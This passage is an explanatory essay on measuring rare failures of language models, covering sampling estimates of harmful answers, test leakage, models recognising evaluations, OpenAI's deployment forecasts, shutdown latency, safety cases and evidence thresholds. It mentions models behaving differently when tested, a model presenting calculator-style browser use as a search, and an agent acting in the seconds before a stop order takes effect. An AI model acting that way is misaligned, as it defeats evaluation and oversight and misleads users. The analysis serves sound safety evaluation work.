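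A single output reveals little about how else a model might answer the same prompt. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, received 313 harmful requests. When it always chose the most likely next word, it answered only 1.6% of them harmfully. When it instead produced 10,000 sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer.

This method estimates r(x) for the exact prompt, if we count a harmless answer as correct. The estimate may not hold for even a slightly different prompt. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk from another small model, Phi-4, was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

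Other methods estimate a small probability in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a rather long reply, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and so on for six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but each stage only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. They used artificially created prompts and warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead work within a reply, repeatedly giving more samples to partly written replies that seem to be heading for a failure.

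These methods can fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that one earlier approach often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Five nines means 99.999% accuracy, or 10 failures in a million, but *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports precise estimates only for models that fail between 100 and 1,000 times in a million.

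Finding failures is different from estimating how often they occur. Zhao describes a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a team that finds 100 ways to make a model misbehave knows what to fix, but not how likely the next user is to see a failure.

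### When the case is unlike the tests

All these rates apply to a new case only if it could have been one of the test cases. This condition can fail in several ways.

A model's accuracy can change with the questions a user asks. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o got 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the model's accuracy for that user is about 87%, but it falls to about 59% if those proportions are reversed. Conditions can also change when the task stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 working sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that they had to reset the system's threshold.

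**Leaked test items.** If a model saw some of the test questions during training, it may remember the answers. If a fifth of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right but only 75% of the rest, it scores 80%, although a user with a new question should expect 75%. Leaks also weaken the evidence from a test record with no failures. If a model passed 1,000 tests but half of them had leaked, only the other 500 count, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

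If one prompt in a million makes a model fail, ordinary users will rarely type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Attackers can also repeat a request. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of working, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of working at least once. An average over ordinary prompts doesn't measure this risk. The defender needs a guarantee that holds for every input, such as a sound certificate, or a limit on what a successful attack could achieve.

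**Models that behave differently when tested.** A model may recognise a test and act more carefully. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to tell OpenAI's tests from real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Test cases and real cases are therefore not exchangeable for a model that can tell them apart, even if people can see no relevant difference, though this doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests.

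Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to avoid this problem by testing new models on real conversations. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, delete its last reply, and let the new model write one. An automated grader then counts how often the new replies contain misbehavior. The researchers use this result as a forecast and compare it with what happens after release.

Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for most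 of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

Even this method leaves some users out. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and didn't include business accounts, file attachments or software that calls the model directly. A law firm that uploads contracts therefore can't assume that the forecasts apply to its work. The method can also miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

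### How developers word safety claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long required safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. The company treats full safety cases as a goal for now and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

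OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated environments. When its staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it tries to protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. These safeguards support different kinds of claim. Isolation limits harm, alignment tests give evidence about the failure rate, and monitoring works as a filter, but none of them shows that a particular output is safe.

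Some of the commitments are precise. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) states that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also states that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. The 35-second claim is good in one respect, because anyone with access could test it and a single slower stop would refute it.

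But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If a problem goes unnoticed for ten minutes, the model has 635 seconds to act. An agent that issues ten commands a second could issue 350 more after the order. To claim a limit on harm as well as time, OpenAI would also have to show how much damage a model could do before it stopped.

Other wording is harder to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company won't deploy models with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Two reviewers could agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether the risks are small enough. The company could state a maximum rate of harm instead, but for the most serious harms that rate would have to be too low for testing alone to support. Vague wording may be more honest than a precise rate that nobody can demonstrate, although it gives outsiders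 little to check.

### Higher stakes need more evidence

How low a failure rate has to be depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a correct output gains B and a wrong one loses L. Using the output is worthwhile in expectation when

p < B/(B + L)

For the user who stands to gain ten minutes or lose two hours, the limit on the error rate is about 7.7%. By the rule for clean tests, 38 tests without a failure would support a rate that low. If an error does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, about 3,000 clean tests are needed. If it does a million times as much, about 3 million are needed.

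A cautious user might also want more than 95% confidence. Raising it to 99.9% requires only 2.3 times as many clean tests, whereas lowering the permitted failure rate by a factor of 100 requires 100 times as many.

OpenAI's rules follow this principle and require more as a model becomes more dangerous. At the "High" level, safeguards must be in place before release. At the "Critical" level, they are also required during development, even for a model the company never plans to release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level. The model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

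The formula also shows why limiting harm can be more practical than testing. When L is much larger than B, cutting L by a factor of 100 reduces the number of clean tests needed by about the same factor. A hospital that can't run 3 million tests of a system that recommends drug doses could cap the doses it recommends and require a pharmacist to approve anything unusual. The hospital would still need evidence that doses below the cap can't seriously harm the particular patient, because a dose that is safe for most adults may be dangerous for someone with kidney disease.
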